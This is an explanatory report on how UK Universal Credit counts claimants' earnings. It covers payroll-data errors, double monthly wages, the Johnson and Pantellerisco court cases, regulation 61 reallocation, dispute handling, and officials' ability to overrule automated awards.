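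The other 84 per cent included families who had not been proven to have emigrated. HMRC ends payments when people do not respond, so it counted some families as ineligible based only on a travel record and the lack of a reply. Some of these parents may have been entitled to the payments. The Detail reports that families in the pilot overturned around 14 per cent of findings of ineligibility on appeal, and people who never saw the letters were unlikely to appeal.

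Even so, silence was some evidence of emigration in this case, because a parent who has emigrated is less likely to get a letter sent to her old UK address. Silence is much weaker evidence of income. Someone hiding a job has a reason to ignore an enquiry, but a person with a correct claim may never see it, as happened under Robodebt. Sarah's silence would not make £1,900 a more likely figure than £1,000.

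An agency may have to act anyway, since it cannot keep paying a doubtful claim forever. It can reasonably infer that the claimant has not supplied the evidence it asked for, and the rules may allow it to suspend the payment for that reason. It should not infer fraud or treat the figure in its letter as confirmed. Before suspending Sarah's payment, the official could try calling or texting her, check that her address is current, and look for payslips already on file. If her employer failed to reply, that should not count against her, because she cannot make the payroll office answer.

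## Counting earnings in the right assessment period

After staff establish how much someone earned, they may still have to decide which month the money belongs to. Universal Credit handles this through reallocation, where staff count a payment in a different assessment period from the one in which the employer reported it. The assessment periods stay fixed.

Someone who becomes entitled on the 28th has assessment periods that run from the 28th of one month to the 27th of the next for as long as the claim lasts. Closing the claim and starting again does not usually change them. *UC earnings and problems*, a guide by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, explains that a new claim within six months keeps the old periods.

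### Two paydays in one period

Suppose the parent in the stylised month has periods that start on the 28th, and her employer also pays her on the 28th. In June 2026 the 28th was a Sunday, so the employer would have paid her on Friday 26 June. The period from 28 May to 27 June would contain two wages, and her award for it would be:

£1,100 − 0.55 × (£2,000 − £400) = £220

The next period would contain no wages, so she would get £1,100. She would lose £220 over the two periods because one allowance would go unused, as in Jennifer's case, where the employer reported late. At 2026/27 rates, each unused allowance costs a claimant £234.85, or £390.50 if they get no help with housing costs.

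The timing makes it worse, because DWP would pay the £220 in early July and her next wage would not come until 28 July. Until then, she would have to live on the £220 and whatever was left of a wage that came two days early. The £1,100 would arrive in August, about a week after an ordinary payday.

A claimant without a work allowance has no allowance to lose. The table uses the same £1,100 maximum award.

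| Claimant | One wage in each period | Both wages in the first period | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £400 allowance, pay £1,000 | £770 + £770 = £1,540 | £220 + £1,100 = £1,320 | −£220 |
| No allowance, pay £900 | £605 + £605 = £1,210 | £110 + £1,100 = £1,210 | None |
| No allowance, pay £1,200 | £440 + £440 = £880 | £0 + £1,100 = £1,100 | +£220 |

The claimant who earns £900 gets the same total, though one payment is much smaller than the other. The claimant who earns £1,200 gets a larger total in theory, because DWP cannot deduct more than her whole award. But a zero award can end a claim, and she would then have to claim again to get the £1,100. Separate DWP rules carry very large surpluses of earnings into later months.

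### The Johnson case

Danielle Johnson claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, the day before she started work as a school dinner lady. Her assessment periods therefore began on the last day of the month. The school paid her £472 on the last working day of each month. She said nobody at the Jobcentre had warned her that her claim date could affect her payments.

She and three other single mothers, Claire Woods, Erin Barrett and Katie Stewart, took DWP to court in 2018. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) includes a calendar for someone with Johnson's periods and a contractual payday on the last day of the month. Of the 12 consecutive periods starting from 31 December 2017, only five contained one wage, while three contained two and four contained none. The taper was then 63 per cent and the court put the allowance at £192, so each period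 without a wage cost the claimant about £121. The total for the four periods was £484, close to Johnson's estimate of about £500 a year.

Awards could vary widely between assessment periods. Woods, who worked for a county council, received £64.91 for a period with two wages and £1,281.19 for one with none. She turned down a promotion because two of the higher wages in one period would have reduced her award to nothing. She also closed her claim in the hope of getting new dates, but the six-month rule gave her the old ones. Later she took a secretarial job with a livestock auctioneer that agreed to pay her in the first week of the month. Barrett, a hospital healthcare assistant, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent.

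Employers could have prevented some of this by following HMRC's advice to report the contractual payday, but that would not necessarily have helped workers whose contracts set payday as the last working day.

### What the courts decided

The women argued that the rules were irrational and discriminatory, but in January 2019 the High Court ruled for them on a point they had not raised. Under Regulation 54 of the Universal Credit Regulations, earnings "in respect of" a period are "based on" the amounts received in it. The judges reasoned that "based on" allows an adjustment when a wage clearly belongs to another month. *Unlawful and nonsensical*, a commentary from Garden Court North Chambers, a group of barristers, suggested that the ruling might also affect people in other situations.

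DWP appealed, partly because of that breadth. Lady Justice Rose, who gave the main judgment in June 2020, accepted DWP's reading of the regulation "with some reluctance". A bonus may reward six months' sales, and a builder may receive a lump sum at the end of a long job, but the High Court's reading gave staff no way to tell which of these payments to move or divide. She thought "based on" simply allowed for adjustments such as leaving out repaid expenses.

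The women still won, because the appeal judges found it irrational for DWP to leave this particular problem unsolved. DWP's barrister had accepted that the problem's effect on them was arbitrary and served no policy, but he argued that other considerations outweighed the case for a solution.

DWP argued that employers paid the women "irregularly". Rose replied that a monthly wage is not irregular just because payday falls on a Sunday, and that DWP moves its own payments for the same reason. DWP also argued that a large system needs firm rules, which inevitably produce hard cases. The judges agreed in general, but the regulations already contained narrow exceptions, and the judges saw no reason why DWP could not draft another.

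DWP's main concern was automation. One official estimated that changing the software would cost at least £7.35 million, while another put the cost of making assessment periods adjustable at many hundreds of millions of pounds. Correcting a case by hand would take about an hour and a half. The court thought perhaps 85,000 claimants were affected. Correcting each case once would therefore take 127,500 hours, or about a year's work for 80 people at 1,600 hours each.

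Rose did not accept that the software was so hard to change. Weekends and bank holidays are known years ahead, and she thought a program could recognise two roughly equal wages when someone's payday fell at the end of a period. She also pointed out that officials had told a minister in 2012 that the system might use thresholds to flag large changes in earnings for investigation. Her view was a reasonable inference from the evidence, but nobody had shown the court working software, and DWP's first remedy was manual.

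Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, traces the double counting to the design of the computer system. On the Court of Appeal's reading, though, the software applied the regulations as written, so better testing against them would not have found a fault.

Will Quince, a DWP minister, told the Commons three days later that the department would not appeal. DWP described those affected as "a small minority of claimants in very specific circumstances".

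When the MP Jonathan Reynolds asked about compensation for past losses, DWP described how it would treat earnings in future. The Upper Tribunal later considered some past periods in *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023), the case of a hospital records assistant to whom DWP had awarded nothing for four assessment periods in 2020. A lower tribunal had refused her appeal because the amended regulations did not apply to those periods. Judge Wright agreed that they did not, but ruled that DWP could not rely on the old calculation either. He told DWP to decide her awards again by a lawful method and noted that it had already made a manual correction for Johnson.

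### What staff may change under regulation 61

To remedy this, DWP replaced regulation 61 of *The Universal Credit Regulations 2013*, the rule that governs the use of RTI. *The Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* made the change, which took effect on 16 November 2020. The new regulation 61 gives staff different powers for inaccurate data, late reports and double monthly wages.

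| Problem | What DWP can do | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable employer, wrong amount or probable missing report | Set RTI aside; it must then determine earnings from other evidence | Employees in RTI |
| Payment reported late or in the wrong period | May count it in the period when the worker received it | Employees in RTI |
| More than one payment from a monthly paid job in one period | May count one of them in a different period | Monthly paid employees only |

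Staff could move Jennifer's late-reported wage back to the period in which she received it. With the stylised figures, each of her two awards would then be £770. Staff could correct a late report for a weekly paid worker in the same way.

DWP needs the separate power for monthly paid workers because their payroll reports may be accurate. In the June example, the employer paid £1,000 on 28 May and again on 26 June, and reported both payments correctly. The Court of Appeal had rejected the women's argument that the old rules allowed DWP to treat such reports as incorrect.

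An official still has to look at what the payments are. Two equal wages a month apart, from the same employer, are a strong sign that payday has moved. A £1,000 wage and a £1,000 bonus on the same day are also two payments from a monthly paid job, but the regulation's stated purpose is to restore a regular pattern, and moving the bonus would not do that. Wages from two different jobs do not meet the test.

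Reallocation is discretionary, since the regulation uses "may" for both kinds of move. By contrast, the software can change an award when new payroll data arrives, without a formal decision by an official. After Johnson, DWP would probably struggle to justify refusing to move a wage in a case with the same facts. It is less clear what staff should do for the claimant with no allowance who earns £1,200. Moving her second wage would restore the regular pattern but take £220 off her total. In *UC and 'double payment' of wages*, Osborne interprets the power as one to use where it gives a more accurate result, and notes that DWP drafted it broadly. The wording does not limit it to cases where the claimant gains.

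### Checking the periods that follow

Moving one wage to another assessment period can leave that period with two wages. DWP's guidance for decision makers, *Memo ADM 27/20* (2020), gives the example of Ingrid, whose assessment periods start on the 28th and whose employer pays her on the 28th or the working day before. In 2021 both 28 February and 28 March were Sundays, so her wages came on 26 February and 26 March. The guidance treats both wages as paid on the 28th. The table shows why, using the stylised parent's figures and assuming a normal payday on 28 January.

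| Period in 2021 | Nothing moved | Only February's wage moved | February's and March's wages moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January to 27 February | 2 wages, £220 | 1 wage, £770 | 1 wage, £770 |
| 28 February to 27 March | 1 wage, £770 | 2 wages, £220 | 1 wage, £770 |
| 28 March to 27 April | No wages, £1,100 | No wages, £1,100 | 1 wage, £770 |
| Total | £2,090 | £2,090 | £2,310 |

An official who moved only the February wage would delay her £220 payment by a month without changing her total. To assign the wages correctly, the official needs to check the calendar and the paydays before and after the double payment.

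Staff also have to correct both awards if DWP has already paid them. In the June example, DWP would owe the parent another £550 for the first period, because her award should have been £770 instead of £220. It would have overpaid her by £330 for the second, so it would owe her £220 overall. If an official corrected only the first award, DWP might later ask her to repay the £330. Regulation 61 lets DWP make further adjustments to avoid counting earnings twice or to keep the pattern regular.

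### Who notices the double payment

When the new rules began, DWP expected claimants to do much of the detection. In a letter to CPAG that Osborne quotes, it said its approach would "involve the claimant letting us know" after seeing the award notification and before payment. It was also collecting more information from new claimants about how often they were paid.

The service now usually opens a dispute itself in these cases, so claimants may not need to ask, but they can't be sure the system has caught the problem. The Royal College of Nursing (RCN), a nurses' union, published a template letter for members whose two wages DWP still counted together after the new rules began.

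There appear to be no published figures for how many payments DWP reallocates, how many double payments the service misses, or how often staff decide against moving one. The court's figure of 85,000 was a rough estimate of the people affected, some of whom would need several corrections a year. DWP says it upholds fewer than 1 per cent of RTI disputes, but it is unclear whether that includes disputes the service opens itself, so the figure cannot fill this gap. DWP could show whether the remedy works by publishing how many double monthly payments appear in each month's data and how many of them it moved.

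### Why four-weekly pay is different

The power in regulation 61 to deal with double payments applies only to people paid "on a regular monthly basis". Removing those words would not solve the problem for people paid every four weeks, because they have 13 paydays a year and only 12 assessment periods.

A worker might have assessment periods that run from the 4th to the 3rd and an employer who pays her every fourth Friday from 8 January 2027. Her paydays on 5 March and 2 April would both fall in the period from 4 March to 3 April. Staff could move the April wage into the next period, but that one already contains a wage from 30 April. They could then move that wage, the one from 28 May, and so on through the year without getting rid of the extra wage. Ingrid's problem ended after two moves because she had one wage for each period.

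Workers paid more often have the same problem on a smaller scale. LITRG explain that an assessment period may contain four or five weekly wages, or sometimes three fortnightly ones instead of two. The table shows 52 weeks for someone who earns £225 a week and has the stylised award and allowance.

| Pay cycle | Award in most periods | Award with an extra payday | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
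| Weekly, £225 | £825 in 8 periods | £701.25 in 4 periods | £9,405 |
| Fortnightly, £450 | £825 in 10 periods | £577.50 in 2 periods | £9,405 |
| Four-weekly, £900 | £825 in 11 periods | £330 in 1 period | £9,405 |
| Monthly, £975 | £783.75 in 12 periods | None | £9,405 |

The yearly totals are equal because this worker earns more than her allowance in every period and so uses all of it. If her employer pays her every four weeks, she has to budget for a fall of £495 in one payment, but unlike Johnson, she does not lose money over the year. Someone who earned less than their allowance in a normal period could lose money, because the unused part would not carry over to the period with the extra wage. The Department for Work and Pensions' staff guide, *Surplus fluctuating irregular earnings*, warns that the double period can bring a reduced award or none at all.

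### The Pantellerisco case

Sharon Pantellerisco did lose money, because of the benefit cap, a limit on the total that a household can receive. DWP lifts the cap for people who earn at least the equivalent of 16 hours a week at the national minimum wage. She worked exactly those hours, caring for her grandmother, for £8.21 an hour. The monthly threshold was:

16 × £8.21 × 52 ÷ 12 = £569.23

Her employer paid her every four weeks, so in 11 of the 12 periods she received £525.44 and missed the threshold by £43.79. The cap then reduced her Universal Credit by about £490 a month. A colleague who worked the same hours at the same hourly rate but was paid monthly would not have been capped.

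CPAG brought Pantellerisco's case in September 2019, according to CPAG's *Universal credit, benefit cap and those paid 4 weekly*. Her lawyers first argued that money she had earned but not yet received should count in the period when she earned it. The appeal ruling in Johnson, which came after her hearing, made that argument hard to sustain. But in the High Court's *R Pantellerisco v SSWP* (2020), Mr Justice Garnham extended the irrationality finding to her situation. He thought her case was even stronger than Johnson's, because her pay was regular and the problem arose in 11 months out of 12.

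In *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021), the Court of Appeal reversed Garnham's decision. Lord Justice Underhill, who had also sat in Johnson, considered the case's similarity to Johnson superficial. In Johnson, a bank holiday had pushed a monthly wage into the wrong month, and DWP could move it back. For Pantellerisco, DWP would have had to count money that her employer had not yet paid. Garnham had pointed out that payroll reports already include a worker's pay cycle, but Underhill thought this did not settle how to count the missing days.

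Despite his decision, Underhill accepted that the losses were serious and that a substantial number of people probably shared them. He hoped DWP would find a solution, but thought ministers should choose it because it would mean departing from a basic principle of the benefit. By then Pantellerisco had solved her own problem by finding a job with the same hours and hourly rate but a monthly payday.

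### Fixed or flexible periods

The best argument for fixed monthly periods is that DWP has to combine a claimant's wage with rent, childcare, a partner's earnings and any second job in a single award. If each job had its own period, staff would need rules for combining the periods and for changing them whenever someone changed jobs. Counting only money actually received also means DWP does not have to predict the next wage, and people cannot choose the period that pays them most.

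DWP also argued that monthly periods match how most people are paid. According to its evidence in Johnson, about 75 per cent of all workers were paid monthly. But Garnham cited figures showing that about 13 per cent of new Universal Credit claimants had been paid every four weeks in their last job, and another 58 per cent on other regular non-monthly cycles. If those figures are right, the pattern across the economy was a poor guide to how new claimants had been paid.

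A flexible start date would help some monthly paid workers. Woods' sister avoided the problem entirely because her periods began on the 15th. In January 2012 the minister responsible for the design wanted to offer monthly paid claimants a choice of dates, which would have made their first period shorter or longer than a month. DWP rejected the idea after further work. It was technically conceivable, since *Part 3 Awards* (2023), the section of the regulations that covers these periods, allows a shortened first period in some cases where DWP corrects the start of a claim. Even with a flexible start date, though, a new job with a different payday could bring the problem back.

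Another suggestion in Johnson was to let claimants carry an unused work allowance forward. The parent in the June example would have an £800 allowance in the period after her month without wages, which would raise her award for that period from £770 to £990 and restore the missing £220. She would still have had to live on the £220 payment in July. Reallocation deals with both the loss and the timing if someone acts before payment.

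For four-weekly pay, the main alternative is income averaging. This would be safer than it was under Robodebt, because DWP has the date and amount of each wage, but it would still be wrong for people whose hours change. The case for it is strongest at the benefit cap threshold, where a shortfall of £43.79 could cost £490. Multiplying Pantellerisco's four-weekly pay of £525.44 by 13 and dividing by 12 gives £569.23, exactly the amount she needed. CPAG pointed out that DWP staff already averaged earnings by hand to decide whether working claimants had to look for more work.

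## Correcting errors that claimants report

Staff can disregard a wrong payroll figure or count a wage in a different assessment period, but the claimant often has to notice the mistake and ask for a correction. This includes some double monthly wages, which the service is supposed to detect automatically. Timms told Parliament in April 2026 that the software misses a small number of them, usually because the pay is irregular or the employer reports it in an unusual way.

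### From the claimant's message to the employer

Suppose Sarah sees the mistaken £1,900 on her statement, which has cut her award to £275. She can telephone, but the quickest way to challenge the figure is through her online journal, where claimants and staff exchange messages. Under DWP's instructions, quoted in CPAG's *Judicial Review Pre-Action Protocol Letter Before Claim* (2026), her work coach or case manager should settle the question from her payslips or bank statements where possible.

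If they can't, they fill in a form for the RTI Support Team, which decides whether to change the earnings figure. If that team doesn't have enough information either, the case goes to a joint DWP and HMRC team, and HMRC contacts the employer. DWP sent 10,698 disputes to the joint team between January 2016 and February 2018, according to a freedom of information response in *RTI earnings disputes submitted to HMRC by UC claimants since January 2016*, a post on the welfare advisers' forum Rightsnet.

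Sarah can look for the source of the mistake herself. Revenuebenefits explains that people can check their online tax account or telephone HMRC to find out what their employer reported. If HMRC's record also shows £1,900, the employer probably reported the wrong figure. If it shows £1,000, the employer may have nothing to correct.

CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023) describes a lone parent who tried in November 2022 to correct an error that had left her with no Universal Credit for one assessment period. HMRC's helpline confirmed that her earnings did not match the figure DWP had used. Her employer thought a reset of its wages system might have sent a cumulative total, but could not trace it. She offered payslips and bank statements, but DWP had not given her a link to upload them. DWP's helpline could tell her only that a case manager would be in touch.

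Some claimants have trouble starting a dispute. In *UC and earnings issues*, another Rightsnet discussion, an adviser describes a man whose former employer was still reporting wages for him. DWP staff wanted him to ask the employer to correct the report before they would raise a dispute, and said that HMRC's information had been "verified". A second adviser suspected this meant only that the payment date and the date of the report fell in the same assessment period, a check that would not detect wages that were never paid.

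If an error is large enough to reduce the award to zero and DWP ends the claim, the claimant can still read old messages in the journal but cannot send new ones. She then has to telephone, write a letter, or print and post a form.

### The right to a formal decision

Sarah's statement says that she can ask for a mandatory reconsideration if she disagrees with it, but DWP may refuse. An automatic change in her award is not legally a decision if it results only from new RTI earnings, so she first needs to get a decision that she can challenge.

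When a claimant disputes the earnings figure, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) must tell her that she may request a decision on her award for that assessment period. If she requests one, DWP must give it within 14 days "or as soon as practicable afterwards." These duties come from regulation 41 of the 2013 Decisions and Appeals Regulations, which cover Universal Credit and three other benefits.

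The 14 days run from Sarah's request for a decision, which may come some time after her first complaint. DWP does not have to get the payroll record changed within that time, and its decision may confirm the £1,900. The reduced award stays in force while she waits. If she asks on 26 June, the 14 days end on 10 July, more than a week after DWP pays her the £275. But a decision in her favour takes effect from the date of the original change, so DWP would owe her the missing £495.

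| Step | Question | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| RTI dispute | Is the earnings figure right? | DWP aims for 7 working days |
| Decision under regulation 41 | What is the award for this assessment period? | 14 days from the request, or as soon as practicable afterwards |
| Mandatory reconsideration | Should DWP change that decision? | Claimant normally has one month to ask; DWP has no fixed limit |
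| Appeal | Does an independent tribunal agree with DWP? | Normally available only after a mandatory reconsideration |

CPAG found that payment statements did not explain the first two steps. People followed the instructions, asked for a mandatory reconsideration and were unexpectedly refused. One claimant, Ben, offered his work coach a bank statement showing that he had not been paid in the month in question. She insisted on a "technical investigation" first, could not say how long it would take, and eventually told him to leave. Another claimant, Syeda F, was similarly refused and later won her appeal. When DWP did answer a dispute, it tended to do so in a journal message without notice of appeal rights.

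Advisers disagree about whether claimants need the extra step. Some on Rightsnet argue that DWP in practice makes a new decision for every assessment period, since every statement mentions the right to challenge it. Others reply that as soon as someone challenges an RTI figure, staff deny there is a decision. One of them guessed that most Universal Credit staff had never heard of regulation 41(3), which requires DWP to tell claimants about their right to a decision.

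DWP can change its position once a case reaches a tribunal. Revenuebenefits describes a claimant whose employer paid them on 31 January 2016 but reported the wage a day late, so two wages counted in February. DWP at first argued that one late report was not enough to set RTI aside. When the case reached the Upper Tribunal, DWP accepted that the employer was at fault for the delay and withdrew. Staff could now fix the same problem by moving the wage, if they agreed to use that power.

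### How many claimants dispute their earnings

DWP has given Parliament several counts of disputes, including figures to January 2019. Will Quince, then a minister, gave the latest count in February 2020.

| Period | Calculations using RTI | Disputed | Upheld | Share of disputes upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 to January 2018 | 3,902,052 | 11,133 (0.29%) | 2,226 | 20% |
| February 2018 to January 2019 | 13,566,745 | 61,246 (0.45%) | 11,636 | 19% |
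| February 2019 to January 2020 | Over 23 million | 107,463 (0.47%) | 20,418 | 19% |

Claimants raised 126,286 disputes in 2022. If each came from a different person, one in 18 working claimants raised a dispute that year. The true share is lower because some people have to dispute the same error repeatedly.

The department prefers to express disputes as a share of RTI returns. Jo Churchill, another DWP minister, told Parliament in November 2023 that fewer than 1 per cent of returns in 2022 had led to a dispute. The two statements are compatible. If there were about 29 million returns in the year, a later DWP figure, then 126,286 disputes would be 0.44 per cent of them. Someone with a return every month could raise a dispute 12 times a year, and 12 times 0.44 per cent is about 5 per cent, or roughly one person in 19.

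Churchill added that around a fifth of the disputes were found to contain an employer's error, or around 0.2 per cent of all returns. A fifth of 0.44 per cent is only 0.09 per cent, so she seems to have taken a fifth of 1 per cent. Her figure may explain DWP's claim that 99.8 per cent of returns were "found to be correct". If DWP subtracted 0.2 from 100 to get this, it was counting every undisputed return as correct.

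These figures are harder to reconcile with Timms' statement in July 2025 that DWP upholds fewer than 1 per cent of disputes. Either the success rate had fallen from about a fifth to below 1 per cent, or he confused the share of disputes upheld with the share of returns disputed. The second explanation seems more likely, since Churchill had used "less than 1%" for the share disputed. In that case, claimants who dispute a figure are right much more often than Timms' statement suggests.

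Even if one in five disputes succeeded, claimants in the other four may also have been right. Before November 2020, DWP treated counting two monthly wages in one assessment period as correct, so people with the same problem as Danielle Johnson would probably have lost their disputes. The counts also leave out people who could not persuade staff to open a dispute, and anyone overpaid has little reason to start one.

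DWP usually replies that errors affect a very small proportion of cases, which is fair as a description of upheld disputes. On the 2022 figures, about 25,000 disputes involved an employer's error, out of millions of returns, but in each of those disputes the claimant had to prove what they had earned.

No newer count seems to be public. When an MP asked in February 2024 for the figure for the most recent 12 months, Churchill replied that the information was "not readily available" and would cost too much to produce.

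### How long a correction takes

In February 2022 Mims Davies, then a DWP minister, said that DWP aimed to resolve all disputes within 7 working days, including those that needed HMRC's help, but that some areas were taking longer. DWP had told CPAG, in response to a freedom of information request, that it did not collate processing times and would have to check every referral to find them. Local offices must have had some measure of delay if Davies knew which areas were late, but DWP has not published a national average.

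Researchers and advisers report much longer waits. *Universal Credit: administrative burdens of automated welfare* (Bennett, Currie and Podoletz, 2024) describes a University of Edinburgh study of 44 claimants in Scotland. The researchers interviewed the claimants in 2022 and 2023, kept in touch with 25 of them for six to twelve months, and found that corrections took around two months. In its letter, CPAG mentions reports of corrections taking up to three months.

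Tess, one of the people interviewed, had an employer who missed one month's report and reported double earnings the next. She contacted her company's human resources department, DWP and HMRC, but could not get her award recalculated. A DWP worker later phoned to ask why her pay had dropped since the month before. DWP gave her £100, and she applied for a crisis grant from the Scottish Welfare Fund. She said it was the third time she had received less Universal Credit because of a mistake at work.

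Her case resembles Jennifer's, in which a late report also put two wages in one assessment period. The interview dates suggest that DWP already had the power to move the late wage back, which would have corrected both awards without a new report from her employer.

Amy, by contrast, was paid too much because her account wrongly showed no earnings for one month. When she queried this, her employer told her it had reported her wages correctly. DWP would not consider her payslips and advised her to wait for HMRC's data. She saved the extra money in case she had to repay it, and never found out what caused the error.

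The refusal is hard to defend, because DWP's own guidance tells staff to ask for payslips, and Amy had no reason to exaggerate her wages. The refusal did not leave her short of money, though it would have left Sarah short. But somebody who had spent the overpayment or had not noticed it would later have owed a debt.

These cases cannot show how common the problem is. The Edinburgh researchers recruited many participants through food banks and community centres, where people with payment problems are more likely to go, and only some of the 44 had wrong earnings figures. Advisers send cases to CPAG because something has gone wrong. DWP may settle most simple disputes within a week and take months over complicated ones, which researchers are more likely to hear about.

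Two of the Edinburgh researchers, Currie and Podoletz (2025), later wrote *Design Problems of Universal Credit & Working Single Mothers* for the charity One Parent Families Scotland. They name inaccurate wage data as one of three main flaws in the benefit's automated payments. The others are mismatched payment schedules, which lead to delays, and problems with childcare refunds, which lead to missed payments. A working single mother could therefore be waiting for DWP to correct her wage data and her childcare costs at the same time.

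### Corrections that the system reverses

Victoria, a claimant in CPAG's 2023 study, stopped receiving Jobseeker's Allowance, another DWP benefit, on 5 January 2020 because she was starting work the next day. DWP's software kept deducting £316.77 a month from her Universal Credit as if she were still receiving it. Her case shows how a correct decision by staff can fail to last, although it did not involve an RTI error.

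| Statement with the deduction | Staff repaid or approved £316.77 | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 12 March | 13 |
| 28 March | 3 April | 6 |
| 28 April | 5 May | 7 |
| 28 May | 28 May | 0 |
| 28 June | 29 June | 1 |

Staff accepted all five times that Victoria was right, repaid £1,583.85 in total, and became faster at correcting the error. But each repayment covered only one month, and the same deduction appeared on the next statement. In May her case manager explained that he would have to make manual payments until the technical team fixed the fault, but she still had to remind him.

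The Child Poverty Action Group explains that some manual changes to an award last only one assessment period. Staff have to set a reminder to repeat the change every month, and they sometimes miss one. One claimant, whose housing costs were wrong, had to call the helpline seven days before each payment to ask for a recalculation.

CPAG argues that a decision to change an award should legally last until the claimant's circumstances change again, but the manual repair in effect makes it temporary. If DWP decides in March that Victoria does not receive Jobseeker's Allowance, it has no legal grounds to go back to the old award in April.

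Payroll errors can repeat. If Sarah's employer has stored the wrong salary, it will report £1,900 again in July. A decision about June does not correct the July report, and DWP will deduct another £495 unless someone intervenes. Claimants in this position, whose earnings DWP has already corrected at least once, can use the CPAG template letter to threaten judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. An appeal tribunal can correct an award, but CPAG says a tribunal cannot order DWP to prevent the error from recurring. The template shows that advisers see such cases, but it does not show how many.

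### What a lasting correction needs

DWP already has the power to do much of what these claimants needed. The table separates existing rules and practice from what would be new.

| Part of the correction | Already exists | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the claimant's evidence | Regulation 61 allows it, and guidance tells staff to ask for it | Better training on claimants' rights and DWP's duties |
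| Pay while the dispute continues | Nothing in regulation 41 requires it | Pay the award that matching documents support |
| Meet a deadline | 14 days for a decision, with an exception; a 7-day aim for disputes | A time limit for mandatory reconsiderations, and published waiting times |
| Change the source record | HMRC can contact the employer | DWP to follow up until the reports are right |
| Check the next payment | Monthly reminders for some manual changes | Keep the correction in force until the record changes |

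CPAG made the proposals on training and deadlines. In 2023 the charity asked for time limits and an online button for requesting a mandatory reconsideration, and it repeated both requests in *Fixing universal credit for families* (2026). It notes that Scotland has introduced such time limits. It also wants claimants to keep access to their journals after a claim ends, so that they can challenge the decision there.

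Paying during a dispute would help claimants most, but paying everyone who asked would also cost DWP the most. Suppose 1,000 people each dispute £495 and DWP eventually upholds a fifth of the disputes. If it paid everyone immediately, 200 people would get a total of £99,000 on time, and DWP would have to recover £396,000 from the other 800. It would be safer to pay only when a claimant's payslip and bank credit match, as Sarah's do. DWP could then pay her the full £770, explain that the extra £495 is provisional, and continue its enquiries.

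Waiting for the employer to correct an error can leave the claimant with no remedy. Timms told Parliament in December 2025 that HMRC is responsible for making sure employers report accurately, while DWP has a process for correcting inaccurate data as soon as possible. According to one adviser on Rightsnet, DWP usually amends an award once the employer sends a corrected report, and without one there is "an ongoing battle". Some National Health Service payroll offices refused to send one. Under regulation 61, DWP can correct the award from the evidence first and seek to have the employer's record corrected afterwards, so claimants do not have to depend on their employers.

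DWP still needs to seek a correction to the employer's record, and to check the next payment when the record changes. Suppose DWP accepts that Sarah earned £1,000 in June, and her employer then tries to offset its June error by reporting £100 for July instead of £1,000. The reported total for the two months is now right, but if nobody adjusts the July figure, DWP will pay her £1,100 instead of £770, and she will owe the £330 difference.

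## Enabling reviewers to overrule the system

DWP can correct Sarah's award without waiting for her employer, but only if the official handling her case is able and willing to replace the £1,900 with £1,000. Many agencies promise that a person will look at each decision, but the value of that review depends a good deal on what the person can see and change.

### Approving an award and reviewing it

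Suppose Sarah's case appears on an official's screen as "Award £275. Approve?" The official can click "yes" within seconds, but that isn't a review, because the official has looked at nothing that could show the award to be wrong. To review it, the official would check Sarah's wage against her payslip and bank credit, and change the award from £275 to £770.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, describe a similar range, from staff simply approving or rejecting the software's recommendation to staff using its output as one tool in making their own decision. They want agencies to state how far staff may depart from the output, since some systems let staff adjust a result only by a set margin. If that margin were 10 per cent of recorded pay, the lowest figure the official could enter for Sarah would be £1,710, and DWP would pay her £379.50.

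| What the reviewer needs | In Sarah's case | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | RTI report, payslip, bank credit | The official can check only the arithmetic |
| The rule applied | Work allowance, taper, dates of the assessment period | A correct wage in the wrong month looks normal |
| Time | Long enough to ask for documents and read them | Approval is the only task the official can finish |
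| Training | How to read a payslip, and when regulation 61 lets staff set RTI aside | The official tells her to wait for HMRC |
| Authority | A way to enter £1,000 and recalculate the award | The official agrees with her and the award stays at £275 |
| No penalty for disagreeing | A correction counts as finished work, just as an approval does | A cautious official approves |

Research summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) suggests that time pressure and complicated tasks may make people rely too heavily on software, and that being accountable to others for a decision reduces this tendency. There is less evidence about training. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban admit that nobody yet knows what it should consist of, and they cite studies in which people struggled to judge the accuracy of an algorithm's advice even after training.

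Extra paperwork can penalize officials for disagreeing with the system, even if no one reprimands them. If a correction requires a written explanation and a manager's signature, and an approval requires neither, a busy official has a reason to approve. The agency could ask for one line of explanation in both cases. It could also hide the calculated award until the official has entered the wage shown in the documents, so that the official forms a view first.

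### Experiments on automation bias

A common worry is that reviewers will show automation bias, accepting the software's output despite contrary evidence. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban quote a definition of the term by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who tested for this bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The result does not rule out that participants deferred too much to both the algorithm and the expert.

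The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either software or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not find it in their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

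Checking a wage is easier than predicting how well someone will teach, because a bank statement can show what was paid. But selective adherence could still affect what an official does before the statement arrives. The official might assume that one claimant with an unexplained £900 has hidden a second job, and that another with the same discrepancy has a careless employer.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist advice they knew might be discriminatory. In summer 2023 it recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and was paid according to how a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier test. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both.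 The researchers told people which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

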